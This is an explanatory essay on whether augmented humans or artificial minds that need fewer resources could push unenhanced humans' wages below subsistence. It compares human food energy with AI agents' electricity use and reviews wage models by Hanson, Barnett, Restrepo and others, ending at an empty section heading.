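# Could persons who need fewer resources gain a lasting advantage over unenhanced humans?

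## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Some economists and futurists argue that persons who need fewer resources could gradually displace people who need more. These persons could be augmented humans, whose bodies or minds have been altered by medicine, genetics or machinery, or artificial minds, meaning software able to do a person's work. Either group would compete with unenhanced humans, and a worker who needs less can accept lower pay. If these workers also became numerous, wages would fall towards what they need, which might be less than an unenhanced human needs. Their spending would also push up the price of land and energy. Unenhanced humans would then hold a shrinking share of income, wealth and population, and perhaps of votes. The advantage would be lasting if it persisted for generations without competition, sharing or legislation removing it.

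The argument is easier to test in pieces. It rests on six premises:

1. Some persons need less per unit of work. The ratio is what counts: an augmented worker who eats twice as much as a neighbour but does four times the work needs half as much per unit.
2. These persons can multiply. One frugal worker changes nothing in a labour market, and several million might.
3. They compete with unenhanced humans for the same jobs, and for the same land, energy and other inputs that investment cannot expand.
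4. They may keep what they earn, and so can save, buy property and pay for successors.
5. No institution offsets the result, for instance by taxing the winners or by stopping humans from selling their land.
6. The lead persists. Unenhanced humans do not catch up by adopting the same technology, and no later rival overtakes the early winners.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, cheap workers do not always take existing jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out that low cost makes it worth paying for tiny tasks that nobody would have hired a human to do, so total spending on labour need not fall. It also warns that humans may still be unable to compete for the jobs they have.

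### Where the argument comes from

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) set the pattern for later versions of the claim. Robin Hanson imagined that engineers learn to copy the structure of a particular human brain into a computer before they learn to write an equally intelligent program from scratch. He called the result an upload. An upload could start work at once, and some uploads would agree to further copies as long as they found the pay acceptable, so wages would drop. Hanson expected total wealth to rise, and he thought almost everyone could be better off, provided that people owned a share of the new economy or that governments taxed uploads and compensated the losers.

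Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a harsher version of the claim in his book *Robot*. In a passage quoted in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he argued that robot industries bidding against each other for matter, energy and space would drive prices "beyond human reach", and that biological humans, unable to afford necessities, would die out. But he added that nobody lives in a completely free market, and that taxes on robot labour could support humans in high style, perhaps for a long while.

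Between 2017 and 2019 the economist Anton Korinek turned the argument into economic models. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, described unenhanced humans and AI entities as competing in a "Malthusian race" for scarce resources. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, dropped the usual assumption that humans are agents who consume while machines are objects in which humans invest. In his framework, both absorb resources and supply labour, and the number of each grows or shrinks with what it absorbs. He told the Darden School of Business that "humans consume food and machines absorb electricity" and that the economic function is the same. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, noted that a machine need not be conscious for this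 to apply.

### Five economic terms

A person's *subsistence cost* is the least they must consume to stay alive, keep working and leave a successor. For a small-town baker, that means food, clothes, a heated room and the expense of raising a child who will one day take over. For an artificial mind, it means electricity, cooling and a share of a computer that will eventually wear out.

Two bakers with one oven make 200 loaves a day. A third has to wait for the oven and adds only 40. The extra output from one more worker is called the *marginal product*, which here is 40 loaves, less the flour. In a competitive market, this sets the pay of all three bakers, since the owner could lose any one of them and be only 40 loaves short. Adding many more bakers without adding another oven therefore lowers everyone's pay, even if the original bakers work as well as before.

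The bakery's corner site opposite the station is a *fixed factor* because nobody can make another one, whereas the owner can buy a second oven. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) lists land, location, energy connections, human attention and specialised computing capacity as things whose supply stays fixed, or adjusts slowly, while AI makes other goods cheap. The difference between fixed and slow matters for a claim about lasting advantage. Power lines take years to build, so a shortage of energy connections could harm households for a while, but it need not last into their grandchildren's lifetimes.

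If the station gets busier, the landlord can charge the bakery more for the corner without improving it. Economists use *rent* to mean this kind of income, which comes from owning a fixed factor. The everyday meaning is broader, because a tenant's monthly payment also covers the building and its repairs.

A *Malthusian economy*, named after Thomas Malthus, who described it in 1798, is one in which population grows until income per head falls to subsistence cost. If a village cannot add to its fields and a better plough doubles the harvest, families raise more children, and a few generations later the larger village eats no better per head than before. Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* described economic history in these terms. While land was the bottleneck, the lords who controlled it held the power and almost everyone else had just enough to live on. After the Industrial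 Revolution, capital and technology grew faster than the number of workers, so labour became scarce and living standards in advanced countries rose roughly twentyfold. Software that does human work would make labour plentiful again. The claim about low-need persons is in effect a forecast that Malthusian conditions will return, with a subsistence cost lower than a human's.

### Two kinds of low-need persons

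Augmented humans are already legal persons, which means they can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, so they can keep what they earn without any change in the law. But they multiply at the same pace as other humans, because they bear children and spend most of two decades raising them.

It is also less clear that enhanced humans would need fewer resources. Korinek and Stiglitz write about wealthy people who buy greater intelligence, and Korinek expects the upkeep of such people to take a growing amount of resources. They would count as low-need only if their output grew faster than their upkeep. Korinek and Stiglitz's closest example of a human who simply needs less is a person who takes drugs to reduce energy intake. They list this among the dystopian ways ordinary humans might survive for a time after machines have priced them out.

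Artificial minds, by contrast, can be copied as fast as computers can be found to run them, and each copy arrives trained. *Economic impact of AI*, a running collection of reports from the research group Epoch AI, includes an estimate that memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million agents running at the same time on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open models. But none of these agents is legally a person, and whatever an agent earns goes to the company or individual running it. An artificial mind could start to accumulate its own wealth only if the law, or at least general practice, came to treat it as a person (an artificial person, in the terms used here). Corporations are a partial precedent, since they already own property and make contracts without being human, as Moravec observed in *The Age of Robots* (1993).

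Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that the two cases may differ only in the short run, because once the richest augmented humans have pulled far enough ahead, one can treat them as a separate species of intelligent agent. That seems plausible for productivity but doubtful for population growth, since a group that grows by having children pushes wages down far more slowly than software that multiplies as fast as factories make chips.

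### Wages, wealth, numbers and political power

Losing out to low-need persons can mean several different things, and a loss of one kind does not guarantee the others.

Low-need persons win work by accepting pay too low for others to live on, so their own wages are low too. Hanson expected pay per head to fall for both uploads and ordinary humans. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the eventual wage floor at the cost of the energy a machine needs to do the work. The essay distinguishes wages from welfare, since people could still live well on dividends, state benefits or charity.

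Wealth depends on who owns things. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a world with cheap substitutes for human labour, light regulation and strong property rights, where human wages fall to about the price of the substitutes and humans who own capital become very rich. Moravec pointed out in 1993 that something more efficient can replace a worker, but an owner stays an owner until he sells. Korinek's slides include a limiting case in which machines are "emancipated but broke". They are free but earn exactly their subsistence cost, and humans collect all the rent on the fixed factors. In that case, persons who need fewer resources could do most of the work and own nothing.

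A group's members can become richer while the group's share of the population falls. Hanson told readers who did not want to be copied many times to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage", with a falling share of the population and of total wealth. Their descendants might be better off than anyone alive in 1994 and still be a small minority.

Whether such a minority would be safe depends on political power. Moravec saw no precedent or motive for giving robots the vote. He counted the vote among the very few advantages humans would keep, and expected them to use it to tax robot industries and live on the proceeds. He called the result a "long, comfortable retirement" for the human race. Hanson, however, thought "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification once a person could make copies. Augmented humans would already have the vote, so the question of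 whether to grant it would not arise.

People have influence through their formal rights, but also because others need their work. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds, in a formal model, that the value of human cooperation goes to zero as AI's dependence on humans ends, however many AIs there are. If that is right, falling wages would reduce humans' bargaining power even in a country where they kept every vote. But if humans lost only their wages and still held the land and the tax system, the result would look much more like Moravec's retirement than like displacement.

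### What a person needs and what a person consumes

The argument about low-need persons depends on both how much they need and how much they consume, which can differ. A lawyer might be able to live on a tenth of her income and still spend all of it. Need limits how far pay can fall, because pay can fall only as far as some capable worker will accept. The price of land and energy depends instead on how much people try to buy. If each low-need person consumed only what he or she needed, each would leave more for everyone else than a human does, and scarcity could come only from their numbers.

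Artificial minds might keep consuming resources after meeting their basic needs. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares computing power to food, since an AI agent cannot run without it, but notes that the comparison breaks down because an agent with more computing power can perform more operations. Human appetite for food, by contrast, is limited. Korinek's entities likewise spend on improving and multiplying themselves as well as on maintenance. A mind that needs very little to survive could therefore still demand an enormous amount of electricity.

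Moravec, by contrast, thought in 1993 that efficient robots would not engage in "frivolous consumption". He expected that, with nobody left to earn wages, money would pile up in the robot industries and goods would go unsold unless human owners or pensioners received the income and spent it. Korinek rejects as a fallacy the idea that an economy needs human demand, because machines could produce for other machines. Korinek's argument is stronger. More hardware is useful to any agent with work to do, and buying it uses up land and energy just as a holiday home does.

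A worker's needs also don't determine what pay the worker will accept. Hanson distinguished limits of subsistence, where uploads could not make ends meet on less, from limits of values, where they would think the pay too low to make another copy worthwhile. He conceded that few productive people today would work for bare subsistence. But copies of the few willing to do so could fill a whole trade, and he expected selection over many rounds of copying to remove "frills", meaning consumption that does not raise long-run productivity enough to cover its cost. Some comforts do cover their cost, so he did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible.

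Designers may also be able to choose what an artificial mind wants. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes a mind whose preferences are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Such a mind would accept lower pay, which would make it a more dangerous competitor for jobs, but it would have little reason of its own to bid for land. A company that owned the mind would still have strong reasons to bid.

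## How much do humans and artificial minds need?

An adult who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day runs on about 116 watts, a little less than two old 60-watt light bulbs. That is 2.8 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. Energy use depends on sex, height and activity. *Effects of body size and countermeasure exercise* (Scott, Green and colleagues, 2023) estimates that imaginary astronauts between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall who did not exercise would use between 93 watts (the shortest woman) and 149 watts (the tallest man).

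The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. That is 14 watts for the 1.70-metre woman in that study and 18 watts for the 1.80-metre man. Most of the food a programmer eats therefore goes to keeping the rest of the body alive, and software does not need that energy.

Farmland covers about 0.6 hectares per person, a little less than a football pitch, and two thirds of it is pasture. People who eat little meat need much less land.

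In rich countries, food is a small part of the energy people use. The United States generates 12,712 kWh of electricity per person per year (Hunner, 2026), or a steady 1,450 watts, which is twelve times the 116 watts a person needs as food. This includes the electricity that factories, offices and data centres use. Adding fuel for cars, heating and industry brings the average to roughly 9 kilowatts, nearly eighty times the food figure. The energy an American needs for subsistence lies somewhere between 116 watts and 9 kilowatts, since it includes heating a room and raising a successor but excludes extras such as a second car.

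### Would smaller people need much less?

The best-known proposal for humans who need less is in *Human Engineering and Climate Change*, where Liao, Sandberg and Roache (2012) suggested that people might volunteer to have shorter children. If proportions stay the same, weight rises with the cube of height, so a modest cut in height removes a lot of mass. They calculated that making the average American 15 cm shorter would reduce body mass by 23% and metabolic rate by 15% for men, and by 25% and 18% for women. Some press accounts, such as Vice's *Is Bioengineering More Efficient Humans the Solution to Climate Change*, give the reduction in men's mass as 21%, but the cube rule gives 23% for a man of average American height.

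The saving seems smaller for astronauts, even with a height reduction of 20 cm instead of 15. Scott and colleagues calculated that a man of 1.60 metres needs 17% less energy than a man of 1.80 metres, and that the difference for women is 12%.

Even on the larger estimate, each person would save only 17 to 21 watts. That is a little over 1% of American electricity use per head, and about 0.2% of total American energy use per head. Liao and colleagues also pointed out that cars burn less fuel carrying lighter people, smaller clothes take less fabric, and shoes and carpets last longer when people weigh less. But a family of shorter people would still have a whole house to heat. A student quoted in BMJ's *A Small Solution for a Big Problem?* (2012) added that small people take more steps to cover the same distance.

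Changing what people eat might save more land than changing how much they eat. The same 2012 paper proposed a skin patch that would cause a mild intolerance to red meat. The wearer might eat as many calories as before and still need much less pasture.

Savings in food matter more where food is expensive, as on a long space mission, where a rocket has to lift every meal. Scott and colleagues compared a crew of four tall women who exercise with a crew of four short women who do not, and found that over 1,080 days the tall crew would need almost four tonnes more food. For men the gap was 5.7 tonnes. On Earth, a lower appetite would help a poor farmer whose household spends half its income on food much more than it would help an American lawyer.

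Arne Hendriks, a Dutch exhibition maker, has proposed going much further. Nautilus' *The Case for Making Humans Smaller* (2015) reports his calculation that people 50 cm tall would consume 2% of the food and fuel that people use now. This is probably too low. Such people would have roughly 2% of today's body mass, but across large differences in size, metabolism scales with mass to the three-quarter power (Kleiber's law), so it falls more slowly than mass. By that rule, they would need about 6% of the food.

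People 50 cm tall would also have much smaller brains. The anthropologist Dean Falk told Nautilus that this need not make them less intelligent, because human brains have shrunk over the past 20,000 years without apparent harm. But that shrinkage was slight compared with what their bodies would require, so it is weak evidence that they could do modern jobs.

The methods proposed for making people smaller also have problems. Liao and colleagues suggested selecting embryos, closing the growth plates early with hormones, or lowering birth weight. Zwarthoed, in *On the limited appeal of human engineering*, replied that tall parents would have to accept embryos from shorter people, and that the hormone treatments can cause weight gain, fertility problems and gallstones. She noted that undernourishing children would make them shorter very cheaply, but it also appears to damage the brain and lowers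 schooling and earnings. She argued that the premise that climate change must be mitigated gives no way to weigh such harms, and that the proposal needs a theory of what one generation owes the next. Undernourishment also fails on economic grounds if it lowers people's output as much as their appetite, because they would need no fewer resources per unit of work.

The proposal also shows how a lower need per person can lead to more people. Liao and colleagues imagined giving each family a fixed allowance of greenhouse gas emissions, and argued that smaller bodies would let parents have more children within it. A family that did so would use as much in total as before.

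### How much electricity does an AI agent use?

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts, and the company's newest chips draw up to about 1,400. At those levels, one chip uses as much power as six to twelve people get from food. But a chip in a data centre handles requests from many users at once, and a large model may run across several chips, so energy per task is a more useful measure of what one artificial mind needs than the power of a chip, which is a poor guide.

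In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates of the electricity used to run AI systems and adjusted them so that they all count the same equipment. The table compares some of the results with the energy in a day's food. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy used in one hour at a rate of one watt. A human body uses about 116 Wh every hour.

| Activity | Central estimate (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
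|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One task delegated to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| One developer's daily use of coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |
| One adult's food for a day | 2,790 | |

The chat figure is fairly reliable. Google measured 0.24 Wh for a typical text prompt, and *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* separately modelled large data centres and estimated 0.31 Wh. The agent figures are much less certain because they come from the logs of two people, and no company has published measurements for its most advanced agents.

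In *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), Couch estimated that his own use took about 1.3 kWh a day. He converted published estimates for an ordinary chat query into energy per token (a short chunk of text), then multiplied by the number of tokens in his logs. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather made a similar estimate of his own use in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026). Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to about 14,000 calls to the model. His central estimate was 170 kWh, or 3 kWh a day, though the true figure could be half or double that. On his heaviest day, with several agents working at once, he used about 11 kWh.

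Most of this activity is rereading. Each time an agent takes a step, the model rereads everything in its working memory, and these reread tokens made up 96% of Hausfather's total. Rereading a token takes much less energy than processing a new one, but nobody outside the companies knows how much less. Hausfather assumed it takes 10% as much, and tried 1% and 25% as lower and upper limits.

Other logs suggest a similar amount of work per task. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) reports that coding agents at an industrial research site used 0.99 billion tokens on 752 tasks over ten weeks, or about 1.3 million tokens per task. At Hausfather's ratio of energy to tokens, that would be roughly 70 Wh per task.

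Agents that run on a user's own machine are easier to measure, because a researcher can meter the device. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) metered an agent working on electrical engineering problems. The agent used between 42 and 102 Wh per attempt and drew 25 to 34 watts on average, about twice as much as a human brain and less than a third as much as a whole body. A smaller model can use much less. In *AgentStop* (2026), a coding agent on a consumer device used about 3 Wh on each failed task. Failures matter for this comparison because an agent that succeeds once in ten attempts uses ten times as much energy per finished task as per attempt.

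Generating an agent's electricity also takes less land than growing a person's food. A solar farm produces an average of roughly 5 watts per square metre of its site over the year. The 0.6 hectares that feed one person could therefore supply about 30 kilowatts, enough to power more than 300 developers' daily use of coding agents.

### Cooling, idle machines, hardware and training

The estimates in the table include cooling and power conversion, which typically add about 13% to the energy the computers use. They exclude machines kept idle in case demand surges, which account for 10% of the energy per prompt at Google. They also exclude training and hardware manufacture. Bahi found no estimate per task that included manufacture.

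Prices give a rough idea of how much these omissions matter. According to Willison (2026), Couch's heavy use would cost about $15 to $20 a day at the prices AI companies charge for tokens. His 1,300 Wh would cost about 22 cents at the average American household's rate. Electricity is little more than 1% of the price, and the rest pays for chips, buildings, training, staff and profit. Competition could remove the profit but not the cost of making the chips, so these costs set a floor under wages that is higher than the electricity bill.

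Hardware also uses up materials. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, noted that human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while computers depend on increasingly scarce minerals that take much energy to recover. He thought the choice between humans and machines for jobs that need little strength or intelligence might depend on which uses less energy, and that humans would not necessarily lose. His argument is strongest for simple physical work, where a person needs no chips. Coding agents already use so little energy that materials would have to become far more expensive to change the comparison with humans.

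The energy used in training is harder to assign to a single task, because a company trains a model once and then runs as many copies as it likes. If training uses 100 gigawatt-hours, it adds 100 Wh to each task when spread over a billion tasks, but only 1 Wh when spread over 100 billion. Humans cannot spread their training across copies, because every worker has to grow up and go to school. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cited an American estimate of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising one child to the age of 18. But an AI company has to repeat the training whenever it replaces a model, and at present companies replace their models within months.

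### Could a mind run on much less?

Some writers have estimated how much computation an artificial mind would need from how much a brain performs, but their estimates vary too widely to be very informative. Sotala reported figures from 10^11 to 10^14 calculations per second for a mind that engineers design from scratch, and from 10^18 to 10^25 for an upload, which has to reproduce a particular brain.

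An H100 performs about 10^15 calculations per second. On that hardware, a mind at the bottom of the range would need less than a tenth of a watt. An upload would need 700 kilowatts at the low estimate and about 7 terawatts at the high estimate, which is twice the electricity the world uses. Present agents are not copies of brains, so the upload figures do not apply to them. The figures suggest that uploads might need a great deal of power on anything like current computers, even if designed minds need little.

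In 1994, Hanson assumed much better hardware. He supposed that a brain needs 10^15 instructions per second, and that engineers could build computers from moving parts a few atoms across. An upload could then fit into a body 7 mm tall, think and move about 260 times faster than a human, and run on 16 watts. For each hour of thought, it would use about as much energy as a human brain uses in 15 seconds.

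This is a thought experiment, because nobody has built such a computer and the instruction count is one guess among many. It is useful mainly for separating what each person needs from what the whole population needs. Hanson wrote that billions of these uploads could live in one high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling. One billion of them would draw 16 gigawatts, the output of about sixteen large nuclear reactors.

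### One task on three measures

Suppose a software company needs a change to its program that would take a developer two hours. Whether an AI agent would need fewer resources than the developer to make the change depends on what one counts.

Humans and artificial minds use similar amounts of power per individual. The AI agents that work for one developer use about 2,150 Wh a day, an average of 90 watts, while the developer's own body uses 116 watts. But it is hard to say what counts as one artificial mind, since a single prompt can start several agents at once, which may stop a few minutes later.

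The agent needs less energy *per unit of work*. Delegating the change takes about 150 Wh. If the developer works eight hours a day, each hour of work accounts for three hours' worth of food, or about 350 Wh, so two hours of her work take 700 Wh. Measured by total American electricity use per person, the same two hours take 8,700 Wh. If the agent succeeds only half the time and the developer spends 20 minutes checking the result, the total rises to about 420 Wh, which is still less than the energy in her food. The agent loses this advantage on short jobs, because a change she could make in under 25 minutes would take less energy in food than the agent would use in electricity.

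The company's decision increases *total* energy use. The developer eats whether or not she makes the change, so delegating it adds 150 Wh. A lower need per unit of work would reduce total consumption only if there were fewer humans or they consumed less.

Bahi calculated that if a billion people each delegated ten tasks to agents and asked chatbots twenty short questions a day, these systems would draw about 63 gigawatts. That is close to what analysts expect all the world's data centres to use in 2026.

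### Energy per task is falling while the total rises

AI systems are rapidly becoming more energy-efficient. Google reported that the energy used by its typical text prompt fell by a factor of 33 in one year. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold annually in recent years.

IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reported that total electricity use by data centres nonetheless grew by 17% in 2025, to 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), and that use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. World consumption was 28,600 TWh, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres of all kinds used about 1.7% of it. The agency expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world total. In November 2026 it was still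 warning that their demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

If energy per task fell tenfold in a year while AI data centres used 50% more energy, the amount of work must have grown about fifteenfold. Some of that growth came from new users and some from harder tasks, because people who once asked a chatbot a question now send an agent to work for an hour. Hausfather attributes the growth to the Jevons paradox, in which efficiency makes a technology cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total consumption rises. He estimates that his own eight weeks of work would have taken 950 kWh on 2020 hardware instead of 170, though he would probably not have done most of it if it had needed that much energy.

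This pattern need not continue. The IEA says that shortages of chips, grid connections and power equipment make faster growth less likely in the next few years, although it sees room for a higher total after 2030. AI also still uses little energy compared with what humans get from food. In 2025, all the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, used about as much energy as 480 million people eat. At the level the IEA projects for 2030, they would use the equivalent of what 930 million people eat.

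## Would cheaper workers push human wages below the cost of living?

An employer cares about a worker's needs only if they affect the price of the work. An AI agent that uses less energy than a developer's body harms the developer only if the agent's owner sells the work cheaply and can supply enough agents to do most of what developers do. In 1994 Hanson described how copying could create a large supply of cheap workers, even if hardly anyone were willing to work for low pay.

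### Copying and the lowest acceptable wage

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100 an hour, and she thinks a copy of herself would find life worth living on $10 an hour. Someone offers to pay for a copy, and she agrees. The copy could also borrow the price of its own computer and body and repay the loan from its wages. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so pay falls, and she keeps agreeing to copies until pay is close to $10 an hour. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, but a large fraction are her copies, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs.

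Without copying, a person willing to work for $10 fills only one post, and the next employer has to offer more. If people can be copied, copies of whoever will work for the least can fill the other posts too, so that person's wage can become the wage for the whole trade.

Hanson expected several things to slow this down. People learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues, which takes time, and a family of identical copies might do badly in trades that need a variety of ideas. The copies might also agree to limit their own numbers and charge more, as software companies charge far more than the cost of one more copy. A few companies that own the best AI models could keep prices up in the same way, but only while no rival sells something nearly as good.

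Companies can run today's artificial minds without their agreement. A company runs another copy whenever the revenue covers the running cost, so this cost takes the place of the lawyer's $10.

Augmented humans would have a much weaker effect, because nobody can copy them and they would need almost the same wage as anyone else.

### What a machine hour costs and what it earns

Suppose a person and an artificial mind can each answer six customer questions an hour for an insurance company, equally well. If anyone can supply another hour of the artificial mind's work for 50 cents, the company will not pay a person more than 50 cents an hour. Someone who works eight hours a day and needs $60 a day to live on must earn $7.50 an hour, far more than the company would pay.

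Now suppose machine hours are scarce, and engineering firms pay $40 for each one. The insurance company would have to pay $40 too, so it would prefer a person at any lower wage. So would other employers, and their competition for workers could raise the human wage towards $40. The machine still costs 50 cents an hour to run, but that cost would set the wage only if the supply of machine hours could grow until their price fell to 50 cents.

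Machines are usually better at some tasks than at others. Suppose a machine checks invoices ten times as fast as a person and designs circuits a hundred times as fast. An hour of human invoice checking frees a tenth of a machine hour, while an hour of human circuit design frees only a hundredth. People therefore have a comparative advantage in checking invoices, though they are worse at both tasks. For an hour of checking invoices, an employer will pay a person up to a tenth of what a machine hour earns. That is $4 if a machine hour earns $40, and 5 cents if it earns 50 cents.

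The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases, and neither wage is enough to live on. Comparative advantage guarantees that there is always some task in which a person saves the most machine time, and that trade can benefit both sides, but it does not guarantee a living wage. Matthew Barnett similarly argues in his essay for Epoch AI that anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage, but that few people would find this reassuring.

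### Would machine time stay scarce?

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks human wages could stay high because computing power is limited. In the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he imagines an amount of computing that could produce $1,000 of value in a doctor's appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce only $200 in the same appointment. Hiring the human still makes sense, because using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medical care.

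Smith argues that cheaper computing cannot undo this, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society bids up the price of AI's best uses. The second step is weak because, although a richer society may spend more on machine time, the price of an hour also depends on how many hours are for sale. If spending grows tenfold and supply grows a hundredfold, each hour earns a tenth as much. Investors have a strong reason to build more machines when a machine hour costs 50 cents and earns $40.

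His better argument is that chips are hard to make for reasons unrelated to energy. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, also doubt that computing power will keep growing as it has. They report that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. According to an analysis they cite, people would remain cheaper for decades in many of the jobs that computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

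But some of their evidence is out of date. They argued that AI might need vastly more computing power to match people, and cited ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which the best AI had scored 16% and people averaged 62%. The best models have since scored well above the human average.

A shortage of chips could protect wages for years, but lasting protection needs a limit that investment cannot remove. Smith concedes that his argument is weakest on energy and land, because humans need them too, and he wants laws that stop data centres from taking too much of either.

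### Why more workers can mean lower pay

Barnett's essay, published in January 2025, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He starts from a standard formula for the output of an economy:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is output, L is the number of workers (human or machine), K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are positive, and they measure how strongly output responds to more labour and more capital. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is

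a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Since a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so adding workers lowers the wage. Better technology or more capital raises it.

If a is 0.6, to take an illustrative value, and the number of workers grows a thousandfold while nothing else changes, the wage falls by 94%. Barnett thinks something like this could happen for a while, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be an enormous task. But he warns that this version of the argument is incomplete, since AGI would also help to build infrastructure and invent better technology.

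If capital grows a thousandfold too, the wage depends on a + b. When the sum is exactly 1, the wage ends up where it began, because doubling workers and capital doubles output. This is called *constant returns to scale*. When the sum is 0.9, the wage halves. The remaining 0.1 is the share of a fixed factor such as land, and each worker now has less of it. This is called *decreasing returns to scale*.

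Halving wages is a small effect for a thousandfold expansion, and doubling the level of technology would cancel it. Workers and capital would both have to increase almost 20 million times for the wage to fall from $40 to $7.50 in this way. If fixed factors were more important and the sum were 0.7, an increase of about 265 times would be enough. The size of the fall therefore depends heavily on how hard land and energy are to replace.

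Barnett's long-term case depends on technical progress ending. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so progress must eventually slow. This argument is convincing for the very distant future, but it gives little reason to expect a slowdown in the next hundred years, when 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by only 2.7.

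He guesses a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are personal estimates, not results of the formula, and they concern wages, not welfare. He also thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives.

The most important part of his argument for low-need persons is that wages would fall to the machines' subsistence cost. In a Malthusian economy with only human workers, a wage below subsistence kills people or leaves them with fewer children, so the workforce shrinks and pay recovers. If machines can live on less, pay doesn't recover. At a wage of $3 an hour, humans cannot support themselves, but machines that cost 50 cents an hour are still profitable, so their owners keep adding them and pay keeps falling.

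### A model in which wages first rise and then fall

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) models how wages could rise through two centuries of automation, as they have, and later fall. As long as computers are expensive, they do only a few jobs, and doing those jobs well makes human work in all the others more valuable, so wages rise with output. Once computers are cheap enough to do the remaining jobs, the model treats human and machine workers as one supply of labour, and wages start to follow the price of computers.

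He tried figures that he considered conservative, with the human population growing by 1.5% a year and computer prices halving every two years. The economy then grows by 4.3% a year without intelligent machines and by 45% with them. But with the machines, wages halve every two years, so a wage of $40 would fall to $7.50 in less than five years. As in his 1994 essay, people could still be better off if they owned enough of the capital.

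The fall is so fast because he assumed that computer prices would keep halving and that investors would keep building machines until the profit was gone. He also assumed decreasing returns, to keep growth in the model from accelerating without limit. That is a reasonable mathematical choice, but it is not evidence that a real economy would behave this way.

### Could machines do everything and average wages still rise?

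*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes constant returns instead and reaches a much more optimistic conclusion about wages. In its model, machines can do any task with enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, must expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, need not. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

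Restrepo's slides on the same model, *We Wont Be Missed*, explain why machines would end up making both bread and wine, even though comparative advantage might suggest leaving the wine to people. With only people making wine, its supply would stay the same while the supply of bread grew with computing power. If people need both, more bread is not worth much without more wine.

A person's wage then equals the value of the computing power that would replace them. If an electrician's hour of work takes 80 units of computing, and each unit could earn 50 cents elsewhere, the electrician earns $40 an hour. Supplementary work that stays human pays less than it would cost to replace the worker, because an employer would use a machine at any higher wage.

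In my insurance example, investors kept adding machines until an hour of work earned only 50 cents. That never happens in Restrepo's model, because nothing is in fixed supply. New machines expand every kind of bottleneck work together, so the last machine is as useful as the first, and building more makes the economy grow without reducing what each one earns.

Labour's *share* of income still goes to zero, even if workers earn as much as before. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could one day reach 10^54 operations per second. Eight billion human brains, at the high estimate of 10^18 each, would perform less than a trillionth of a trillionth of that.

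Restrepo also proves that average wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A representative 1% of workers could move to a zone without AGI and work as people used to, producing what they earned in the old economy. If they were producing less than that outside the zone, the move would increase total output. But a competitive economy already arranges its workers to produce as much as possible, so they must be earning at least as much outside the zone.

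The proof does not account for the land and energy that people in the zone would need, and they would have to outbid the AGI economy to get them. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if output depends on scarce resources other than computing and human skill. He adds that AGI could help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that wages and rents taken together would still rise. The people at risk would then be workers who own no land.

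Thompson and colleagues also object that the proof compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, and that it is unclear whether workers would gain compared with today's partly automated one. They doubt that workers would keep receiving the value of what they produce if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power. Even if average pay did not fall, some workers could lose heavily. In Restrepo's model, an accountant's pay can fall steeply while a plumber's rises.

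### The two assumptions that matter most

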